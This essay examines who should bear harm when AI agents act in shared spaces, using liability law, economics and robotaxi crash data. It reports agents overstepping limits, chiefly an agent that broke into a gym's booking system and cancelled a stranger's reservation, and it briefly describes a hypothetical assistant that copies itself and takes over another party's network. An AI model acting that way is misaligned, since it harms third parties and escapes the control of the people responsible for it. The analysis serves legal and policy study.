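# Who bears the risks when AI agents act in shared spaces

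## What AI agents do in shared spaces and whom it affects

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making bookings, editing code, changing online records or driving a car, without a person approving each step. Much of this happens in places that other people also use, so an agent's mistake can harm people who neither chose the agent nor benefit from it. Who should bear that harm is partly a legal and economic question, but it is also a political question about who gets a say before an agent starts work in a place that belongs to no single user.

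A small case from Australia shows most of the problem. On 10 August 2026 the ABC, the country's public broadcaster, reported that a Melbourne man had asked an agent to get him into a popular fitness class, and that the agent had allegedly broken into the booking system and removed another customer. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest retelling. The man, who works for an AI company, was running OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks, and had connected it to Anthropic's model Claude. The agent first booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that he was now third.

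He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The agent wrote that the removed customer would have to join again, "which would put them at the back", according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). Nobody appears to have told the customer what happened.

The evidence for this is thin, resting on the user's own account and the messages the agent sent him. The events date from April 2026, and the user has since deleted his blog post about them and declined to speak to the BBC, whose story appears in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The booking software company would not discuss the matter, and none of these reports includes the removed customer's account. Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the customer lost a place in the class itself, while fuller accounts describe a place on the waiting list. The order of events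 is also disputed, which matters a good deal for how much the user is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the user had in effect directed the agent to get around the gym's restrictions, since he asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. The ABC reported that the cancellation came before he asked.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage in the gym case was trivial by comparison, but the case is easy to analyze because one person delegated a chore and one identifiable stranger lost something.

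### The people around an agent

Researchers disagree on what "agent" means. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, define it as an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change the state of its environment, unlike a chatbot, whose text has no effect until a person acts on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, emphasize that the user does not approve every step, and that the attention this saves is part of what the seller offers. The gym agent fits both descriptions.

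An agent involves three parties: the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who puts the agent into operation; and the user, who gives it a task. Here the developer was Anthropic, and the user was also the deployer because he set up the agent himself. The programmers who wrote OpenClaw don't fit neatly into any of these roles, since they neither built the model nor ran the agent. Such chains of parties are common. According to Axios, a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customises and deploys the agent, and the user might share responsibility for a single harm.

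A third party is anyone affected by an agent who is not its developer, deployer or user. The removed customer is a clear example. The gym is also a third party, but third parties are not necessarily blameless. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer who spoke to the ABC, included the operator of the vulnerable system among those who might be liable.

A shared space is an online or physical place used by people who did not agree among themselves to admit the agent. A gym's booking website is one example. Each customer signed up with the gym, but the customers never agreed with one another that software could act there on anyone's behalf.

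Wikipedia is a different kind of shared space, a public record that volunteers maintain. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that wrote and added to articles until the site's editors banned it. The third parties affected include the editors, who spent time on the problem, and any reader who relied on the text.

On a street, the deployer might be a robotaxi company and the user its passenger. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the hypothetical example of an autonomous vehicle running a red light. Anyone on the crossing would be a third party and, unlike the gym's customers, who can close their accounts, can't practically stay off the road.

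### Why delegation puts costs on outsiders

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. For example, a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke even if they don't buy or sell its goods. An AI agent creates externalities when it carries out a task a user has delegated to it and affects people who had no part in the arrangement between user and agent.

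Riedl and Desai point out that computer science usually models only an agent and the person who sets its objective. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has always also included the third party with whom the agent deals. This law lets the third party hold the principal, who gives the agent its authority, to any deal the agent was authorised to make. If the agent exceeded its authority and the third party lost money, the third party can sue the agent. Riedl and Desai describe these rules as a protection against negative externalities, since otherwise a principal could keep the good bargains an agent made and disown the bad ones.

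The rules apply only partly to the gym. A software agent has no money and no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Riedl and Desai also mostly consider sellers as the third party, and a seller deals with the agent directly and can refuse the transaction. The removed customer never dealt with the agent and was closer to a bystander, and rules about who is bound by a contract do little to help bystanders.

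Riedl and Desai were also fairly optimistic about accidents. They thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective would find and carry out a plan that plainly hurt others, and they expected the checks already built into online commerce to stop many of the remaining errors. If the reports are right, the gym agent carried out such a plan on an ordinary errand, and those checks didn't stop it. One case doesn't refute a claim about likelihood, but it does show that the checks are only as good as those on the least careful website an agent visits.

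According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an agent's externalities are harder to deal with than a factory's because they are harder to trace and can occur at a larger scale. In their example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a misleading instruction on a vendor's web page and stops buying from the vendor's rival. The rival loses revenue though it had no part in the delegation. The loss is difficult to trace because the page, the model, the purchasing authority and the infrequent reviews all contributed to it. The agent also places forty bad orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would place one.

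Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much freedom to give an agent, and with one change it shows what an externality does. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa).

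When the harm h is smaller than the review cost c, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is a = (c − h)/(2βh), as long as that is below 1. With β at 1.5, this share is 78% when the harm is 0.3 times the review cost and 8% when it is 0.8 times the review cost.

Now suppose the true figure is 0.8, but 0.5 of it falls on strangers and the user counts only the 0.3 that falls on him. He will leave 78% of actions unreviewed, when the full figure would justify only 8%. In units of one review, his own burden per action falls from 0.94 to 0.73, while the strangers' burden rises from 0.05 to 0.84. He can do this without being malicious or, by his own standards, careless. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has estimated these quantities for a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge.

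*Delegation Rights* (2026) models agents that operate a person's account on an online platform. The harms it lists for platforms and third parties include privacy leaks, fraud, extra load on the system and security weaknesses. In the model, these harms shrink as the agent's side invests more in prevention, but each further investment reduces them by less, and they never reach zero. Some risk to outsiders therefore remains even when the developer is conscientious.

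### Harm, exposure and benefit

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish people who have been harmed, people who face a risk that has not materialised, and people who benefit. The gym had all three, and they are harder to tell apart than they seem.

The removed customer was harmed. People who later wanted the places that the agent had booked months early may also have been harmed, though nobody could name them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor whose entry on the case, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), counts this kind of unfair access as harm to other users. However, an AI system wrote that text, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

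Everyone else with a reservation that the agent could have cancelled was also exposed. They lost nothing, and most of them presumably still don't know they were at risk. Their exposure still matters because no one knows in advance which customer will be harmed, so exposure is the only thing anyone can act on before the harm happens.

The user gained a place in the queue, and so did the customers who had been second and third, without asking for it or knowing why. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that a complete account of an agent's effects would have to weigh such third-party gains against the losses. Other customers may also have benefited, because the user had the agent write to the software provider about the weakness it had found.

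Who bears the risk depends on how far the people who benefit from agents overlap with the people agents can harm. If every member of a gym uses an agent, each saves some time and runs a small chance of losing a place, so the arrangement also serves whoever gets bumped. If only one member has an agent, a cancellation does the same damage, but the other members carry the risk for his convenience. The Next Web, citing WIRED, reports that most people have never used an agent, which puts the Melbourne gym closer to the second case. Total harm could be the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them by measuring total harm alone.

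### A right to refuse and a right to be paid

Suppose the law does want to protect the person at the front of the queue. It still has to choose how, and the standard vocabulary for that choice comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Their term for an interest that the law protects is an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must get the holder to agree, at a price the holder accepts, and the holder can simply say no. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage it without asking, provided they pay compensation that a court or another outside body sets. (The third term in their title, inalienability, covers things the law does not let people sell even when they want to.)

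The article's main worked example was pollution. Neighbours might have the right to stop a factory's smoke, or only the right to payment for the damage. The factory might instead have the right to pollute, and neighbours who wanted clean air would have to pay it to stop. Calabresi and Melamed added a possibility that earlier writers had overlooked, in which the neighbours can shut the factory down but must compensate it. Whose interest the law protects is therefore a separate question from whether the protected party can refuse or only demand payment.

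Whether a property rule or a liability rule works better depends largely on transaction costs, the trouble and expense of finding the other party, bargaining, and enforcing the deal. Krier and Schwab, in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, trace that idea to the economist Ronald Coase. A right to refuse works well when transaction costs are low, because someone who values the thing more can buy it, but when they are high it can block exchanges that would leave everyone better off. According to *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986), a liability rule avoids this problem by letting the person who values the entitlement more take it and pay damages. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* adds that a right to refuse suits things that are hard to price in advance, while payment suits things with a clearer value.

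For the gym, these two tests lead to opposite conclusions. Bargaining was close to impossible, since the customers on the list were strangers and the agent worked faster than anyone could have negotiated, which favours payment. But a place at the front of a waiting list has no market price, and we can only guess what it was worth to the person who held it, which favours refusal. Legal scholars also disagree on the general question. Epstein (1997), in *A clear view of the Cathedral*, argued for the dominance of property rules, against others who were readier to let people take first and pay later.

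The gym's customers already had something like a right to refuse, since other people were presumably never meant to cancel their reservations, but the software did not enforce it. A right to payment would have failed too, because the customer did not know there was anything to claim. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents and found a clear route for contesting an agent's action in only one.

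### Four answers

Four positions on who should bear these risks follow from this, and each would give the removed customer something different.

- **Accept the risk if total harm falls.** The removed customer would get nothing for the lost place, beyond a share in whatever safety or convenience agents bring to people in general.
- **Make deployers pay.** The removed customer would get money, set by someone else's estimate of what the place was worth, and in this case the bill would go to the man on the waiting list, because he was the deployer as well as the user.
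- **Require consent.** The removed customer would get a veto, the power to stop the agent from touching the reservation or, in a stronger version, from using the booking site at all.
- **Give the affected a part in the decision.** The removed customer would get representation, for instance a seat for gym members when the gym decides whether to admit agents and on what terms, but no power to block the decision alone.

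In Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, compensating people harmed by deployers is a liability rule, and requiring consent is a property rule. Accepting the risk leaves the people who run agents entitled to impose it. Representation falls outside the scheme because it concerns who chooses the rule. A gym's members, for example, could use their seat to vote for any of the other three options.

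## The case for accepting the risk when total harm falls

Leaving the removed gym customer with nothing sounds harsh, but in much of ordinary life people already impose risks on others without asking. Anyone who drives across a town slightly raises the chance that a stranger there dies in a crash, and a household that heats with coal adds a little to its neighbours' health risks. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone could veto the risks other people put on them, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Steigleder, who starts from individual rights, also accepts in *Risk and Rights* that a right against every such risk would drastically restrict people's freedom to act, but denies that imposing risks is generally unobjectionable.

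The position is stronger still when an agent replaces something more dangerous. If robotaxis hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, a pedestrian who vetoes them faces a higher chance of injury from human drivers. Hansson, a critic of this way of thinking, gives its best statistical support. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Over so many journeys, chance largely evens out, so about 100 more people will actually die each year under the optional rule. Anyone who prefers that rule on principle has to justify those deaths.

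### Winners who could pay

Economists use the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, to evaluate changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay them.

Suppose a robotaxi service opens in a town. A thousand riders each save $50 a year on trips. A hundred cyclists never use it and have more collisions than before, which cost each of them an average of $200 a year. The riders gain $50,000 and the cyclists lose $20,000, so the service passes a test that compares total gains with total losses. Each rider could give up $20 to cover the cyclists' losses and still keep $30. But the service also passes if the riders keep the whole $50 and the cyclists get nothing.

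In this example injuries went up. The Kaldor-Hicks test counts every gain, including convenience, so an agent can pass it while hurting more people than before. Accepting a risk only when total harm falls is therefore a more demanding rule, and easier to defend. Both rules add up effects across people without considering who bears them.

### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson objects to that. A polluting factory may bring Sweden as a whole more benefit than harm, while the people next door carry all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the money. In his starker example, gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from venting. Hansson argues that a rational person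 could still refuse to send him, because of the risk it places on one individual.

Hansson starts instead from a presumption that nobody may put another person at risk, and looks for the conditions that override it. Requiring a benefit to the exposed person that outweighs her risk would end all car traffic, since she doesn't benefit from strangers' driving. Letting people exchange the same risk, so that she may drive because they may, would allow driving but not much else. For example, she might live near a factory whose product she never buys, while someone near a distant factory bears the risk of making what she does buy. So he widens the exchange to a whole social system of risks that leaves her better off. This condition is still too weak, because it would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than outside society.

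His final condition is that the exposure must belong to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this condition preliminary and does not say how to measure a fair share. But it requires a defender of the technology to explain why this particular person should face the risk, as well as showing that the risk is worth taking overall.

In the example, exposing the cyclists to risk doesn't meet Hansson's condition unless the riders pay them or the cyclists gain from some other part of the system. If the robotaxis made cycling safer, the cyclists would benefit without being paid. Crash rates for each group of road users are therefore more informative than the total.

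### Driverless cars against human drivers

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, and injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common.

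Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The closest figure for people inside the robotaxi is the rate of crashes that set off its own airbags, which was 95% lower.

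These percentages depend heavily on the human baseline. Waymo builds it from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure because the federal road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to roughly 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The baseline does not adjust for time of day because Waymo lacks the data.

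Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, including people outside its cars. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts each vehicle in a crash rather than each crash. When two human drivers collide, the miles both have driven count towards the human total, so counting their collision once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

A defender interviewed in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that the analysis would be more credible from someone else, but said anyone could check the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, has now done so. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Because robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver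 would never mention to the police, the researchers read the account of each incident and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

This does not depend on Waymo's method, but it does depend on its mileage figures, which no federal rule requires Waymo to publish. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than the human average does not make a robotaxi "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are.

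Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across all the driverless operators that report to the regulator. Someone was hurt in 66% of comparable human crashes, 28% of driverless crashes, and 44% of driverless crashes where the car had people in it. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The issue hardly matters for people outside the car, because they are no safer when it is empty.

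### Does every group gain?

The independent study is much less reassuring about particular groups than the company's study, mainly because there were so few crashes in 50 million miles. The table's last column shows Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so a figure below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower.

| Group | Injury crashes in 271 million Waymo miles | Expected from human drivers, by Waymo's baseline | Crash rate ratio in the first 50 million miles, from Teoh and colleagues (95% interval) |
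|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

All three intervals include 1, so that evidence alone does not show that any of these groups was better off. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes.

More miles have helped since then, but the two studies also disagree about how often human drivers crash. Waymo's baseline implies 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.05 police-reported cyclist crashes of any severity. Much of the difference probably comes from Waymo's two adjustments, since the institute used whole urban areas and did not adjust for unreported crashes. At the institute's rates, human drivers would have about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over 271 million miles. Waymo had 7 with pedestrians, which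 is far fewer, and 9 with cyclists, a difference that could easily be luck. This comparison is rough, because Waymo's counts include only injury crashes and the institute's rates include only police-reported ones. Waymo's baseline is probably more accurate for the streets it uses. Still, the case that pedestrians gain is strong, while the case that cyclists gain depends a good deal on the choice of baseline.

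There is even less evidence on deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, and Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion. The campaign group Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls this claim wrong, and the numbers support that view. Waymo's latest figures imply about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or one per 90 million. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles, without counting other serious crashes. For Impact NYC's claim to be true, New York's professional drivers would have to be extraordinarily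 safe, though they are a fair comparison because robotaxis would replace them.

None of this transfers to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Most operators don't publish usable mileage data, so outsiders can't tell whether their crash rates are closer to Waymo's or Cruise's.

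The number of crashes can also rise while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American autonomous vehicles had 9.4 incidents involving injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But they drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the number of incidents rose about 1.9-fold. Some of the fall in the rate may be due to the regulator no longer requiring reports of the most trivial damage from June 2025.

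Whether total harm fell depends on how many human-driven miles the robotaxis replaced. At Waymo's reported injury rate, 100 robotaxi miles cause as many injuries as 18 human-driven miles. So the service reduces injuries if every 100 miles it drives, including those without passengers, replace more than 18 human-driven miles. That seems likely for a taxi service, and Waymo makes a similar argument.

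### "Could compensate" and "does compensate"

Suppose Waymo's figures are right and its cars injured 7 pedestrians where human drivers would have injured 93. Those 7 would probably have got home unhurt if humans had been driving, and under the Kaldor-Hicks test they have no claim on the riders or the company. A critic quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares this to a drug trial, where a company can't excuse a death by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is good in that regulators demand evidence before a drug reaches patients, but it understates the problem, since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part.

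Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody knew in advance which 7 people would be hurt, and that every pedestrian in the city had a lower chance of injury than before. Hansson's condition also applies to exposure to risk, so robotaxis that make a pedestrian safer could meet its requirement that the system work to her advantage. Whether the system is also equitable is a separate question, because the company keeps the fares and the pedestrian gains only a lower risk. Accepting the risk is compatible with paying the injured, since paying them would not undo the safety gain.

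Defenders also say that critics hold machines to a standard nobody applies to people. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains, in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only marginally safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Both arguments are persuasive only where someone has shown that the machine is safer.

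### Software agents

That is much harder to show for software. The road comparison draws on police records, mileage estimates and surveys of what the police miss. An equivalent for booking agents would need to count the errands done and the outsiders harmed, both for agents and for people doing the same errands by hand. Without measured harm rates from real deployments, even the figures for agents are mostly missing. Many of these harms would also go uncounted, as the one in Melbourne probably would have if the user had not written about it.

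It also isn't obvious what the agent replaces. A robotaxi replaces a driver who might have hit the same pedestrian. Without his agent, the man in Melbourne would presumably have stayed fourth in the queue. Few gym members break into booking systems, so the human baseline for that harm is close to zero. The argument could be stronger for routine office work, where human clerks send payments to the wrong account and an agent that did so less often would leave outsiders safer.

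Hansson notes that a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people means fewer expected deaths than a 1-in-10 chance of killing one, but that someone who faces such a choice only once can't rely on the average. Average harm is a fair guide for the small errands that software agents run in enormous numbers, but a poor one for a rare break-in that affects thousands of people at once.

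## The case for making deployers pay

A city that allows robotaxis because they injure fewer people must still decide who compensates a cyclist hit by one. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Many economists and lawyers think the winners should have to do so, for two different reasons. One is that people who pay for the harm they cause will cause less of it. The other is that they owe the money, whether or not paying it changes what they do.

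### Bringing the cost back

The economic argument starts with the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he used the example of railway engines whose sparks damage the woods beside the track. A railway that doesn't pay for this damage has no reason to spend money on catching the sparks, or to cancel a train that earns less than the damage it does. Pigou proposed that the state charge for such damage, for instance through a tax.

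Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that such harm depends on both parties. Sparks burn a wood only if somebody has a wood next to a railway, and moving the trees may be cheaper than altering the engines. If the railway and the landowner can bargain for free, they will choose the cheaper solution whichever of them the law favours. Coase did not think bargaining was usually free, and where it is costly the legal rule affects what people do.

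*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies this to AI agents. A business that chooses an agent can negotiate with the developer or buy from someone else, though Herbosch doubts that this works well, because a developer can't fully describe the flaws of a system it can't fully predict. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car had no chance to bargain, because she didn't know the car used AI. Making her bear the loss doesn't teach her to avoid it either.

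In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the American economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell analyzed accidents between strangers. The harm an activity does depends on how carefully people do it and how much they do it. A driver can reduce the risk by slowing down or by driving less. Someone who pays for all the harm they cause has a reason to get both decisions right.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a stranger $5,000 of harm each time it does a certain job, an expected harm of $50. The deployer can spend $30 per job to make the agent stop and ask a person before it touches anyone else's account. This cuts the chance of harm to 0.2% and the expected harm to $10, a $40 reduction for $30. A deployer who owes nothing for the harm will skip the check and save $30. A deployer who must pay for all of it will add the check, because the expected loss is $50 without it and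 $40 with it, counting the $30 for the check.

This depends on the stranger finding out whose agent it was. If only one victim in four can, the deployer's expected payments are $12.50 without the check and $2.50 with it. The check then saves the deployer $10, less than its $30 cost. Courts could multiply the damages by four, to $20,000, which would restore the saving to $40, but one victim would get $20,000 and the other three nothing. Helping more victims find out whose agent harmed them would improve both deterrence and compensation. In this example, the check pays for itself once three in four can do so.

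A deployer may also have too few assets for liability to change its behavior. If it has only $1,000 to lose, the check lowers its expected payments from $10 to $2. That $8 saving is less than the check costs, so the deployer again goes without it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and multiplying the damages has no effect on it. The deployer would need at least $3,750 at stake before the check was worth buying, or $15,000 if only one victim in four could identify the deployer, even with the multiplied damages.

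Both problems can occur together, as they may have in the gym case, where the deployer was one man running a free program and the removed customer apparently didn't know about him.

### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took care, while under negligence they must pay only for harm that reasonable care would have avoided. American courts decide what care was reasonable by weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of the available precautions, so a court with good information would find it negligent to skip the $30 check.

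The difference appears when the job is barely worth doing. Suppose it is worth $35 to the deployer and that victims can always identify the agent and collect.

| Rule | Deployer's expected cost without the check | With the check | What the deployer does | Expected harm that strangers bear unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $30 | Runs the agent without the check | $50 |
| Negligence | $50 | $30 | Runs the agent with the check | $10 |
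| Strict liability | $50 | $40 | Doesn't run the agent | $0 |

Even with the check, the job costs $40 in care and harm and brings in $35, so it leaves people worse off overall. Only strict liability stops it, because under negligence a careful deployer owes nothing for the remaining harm. In theory, a court could find that using an agent at all was careless. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, think that unlikely, since courts don't weigh the costs and benefits of every SUV trip. They also expect victims to struggle to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have worked, because people understand so little about how to prevent these failures.

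Negligence has an advantage when victims can reduce the risk themselves. A gym that recovers every loss has less reason to fix its booking software. Under strict liability, courts can address this by reducing the award to a careless victim. The customer at the front of the queue couldn't have taken any precaution anyway.

### Risks not returned

The deployer would have the same incentive if it paid a fine to the state, so none of this explains why the money should go to the victim.

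George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, gave a reason in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He thought much of tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs outside contracts, rested on reciprocity. Drivers on the same road put each other at roughly equal risk, so a driver who injures another owes compensation only if he added to that risk by driving badly. A pilot whose plane falls on a house has put the people inside at a risk they never imposed on him, so he owes them compensation however well he flew. Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks is similar, but Fletcher's remedy for an unequal exchange is payment.

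People who don't use agents face risks from other people's agents and impose none in return, so on Fletcher's view they should be able to claim compensation without proving fault. If every gym member had a similar agent, members could claim only for carelessness. A pedestrian seems to have a no-fault claim against a robotaxi even if most people use robotaxis, since she endangers hardly anyone. By the same reasoning she should have one against human drivers, but American law mostly requires her to prove negligence.

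American courts already impose strict liability for a few unusual and dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Weil and colleagues explain that one widely used test covers activities that are not in common use and that pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. They think most courts would hesitate to put software in that group. The case for including AI agents also weakens as they become more common, and some of the harms they can cause, such as a lost booking, aren't physical.

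### User, deployer or developer

In most agent accidents, several people could have prevented the harm, and scholars disagree about which should pay. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, leans towards making developers pay, because they control the design, training data and safeguards and so can often prevent harm most cheaply.

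Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would treat agents as employees. But an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and Weil and colleagues note that no court has held software liable for one. It is also unclear who the employer would be when one company trains the model, another turns it into an agent and a third sells it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) raises another concern about borrowing from the law of agency. The less control a person has over an agent, the less likely that law is to hold the person liable, so operators could avoid liability by not supervising their agents. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the worked example, these are whoever can add the $30 check and whoever has $5,000. Between a large developer and an individual user, both criteria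 will often point to the developer.

Herbosch would let people who never chose to deal with the agent claim against both developer and deployer. The deployer's duty would grow with what the developer had told it about the agent's limits, and in simple cases would come close to strict liability. That seems a sensible way to divide liability between two companies, but it is harder to justify to the cyclist, whose claim against the deployer would depend partly on how well the developer had explained those limits.

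Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, divides responsibility according to what passed between the person and the agent. A court would take the particular step that did the harm and check four things in the agent's log:

- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the permissions the agent had;
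- whether it was a high-risk step, for example one that affected a third party or couldn't be undone, and went ahead without confirmation.

If the agent's step was a bad means to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer that left the agent so unconstrained is then mainly responsible, though a user who knowingly gave it blanket freedom shares the blame. If the agent replaced the user's goal with its own, Yao holds the developer, not the user, strictly liable for a defective design.

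The gym case looks like an example of bad means, since the cancellation moved the man closer to the class he wanted. It affected a stranger, and according to the ABC, nobody had approved it. A full log would also settle the dispute over the order of events. But the man was both the deployer and the user, so under Yao's rule he would be responsible, perhaps along with the programmers of OpenClaw.

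The comparison with contractors has the problem Kolt raises, that a user who delegates everything keeps less responsibility than one who supervises. Yao would address this by moving the liability to a company, so that the victim still has someone to sue. Yao would also require agents to ask before high-risk steps and to keep tamper-evident logs. If the logs were missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled the logging.

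### Proving it

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer can reply that its AI agent was too opaque for anyone to foresee what it would do. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, rejects that defence because developers could have built simpler, more transparent systems and chose large neural networks for their better performance. In one of Abungu's hypotheticals, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the stove while the resident sleeps, and she suffers serious burns. On this argument, the agent's developer should not benefit from having built something it couldn't predict.

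Abungu proposes a narrow change. In American states where foreseeability helps decide whether a defendant owed the victim a duty, courts would accept as generally foreseeable that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote would still depend on the facts of each case. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the gym customer.

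Abungu answers the obvious objections. Companies do spend a lot on making their models easier to interpret, but only after choosing performance first, and courts have often found that a whole industry's customs fell short of reasonable care. A harder problem is that no simple, transparent program can run a person's errands, so companies had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. Courts applying negligence rarely examine that choice. Abungu's argument therefore supports strict liability better than it supports a reformed law of negligence.

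Haykel suggests a different way to help victims with proof. If a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, a court would presume the developer liable until the developer showed otherwise. Haykel also warns about shared-fault rules, under which a claimant who is even 1% to blame recovers nothing in four American states and the District of Columbia. These rules matter most to users, who often made some mistake themselves, but they could also hurt a gym with badly protected software.

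All of this assumes the victim has found someone to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

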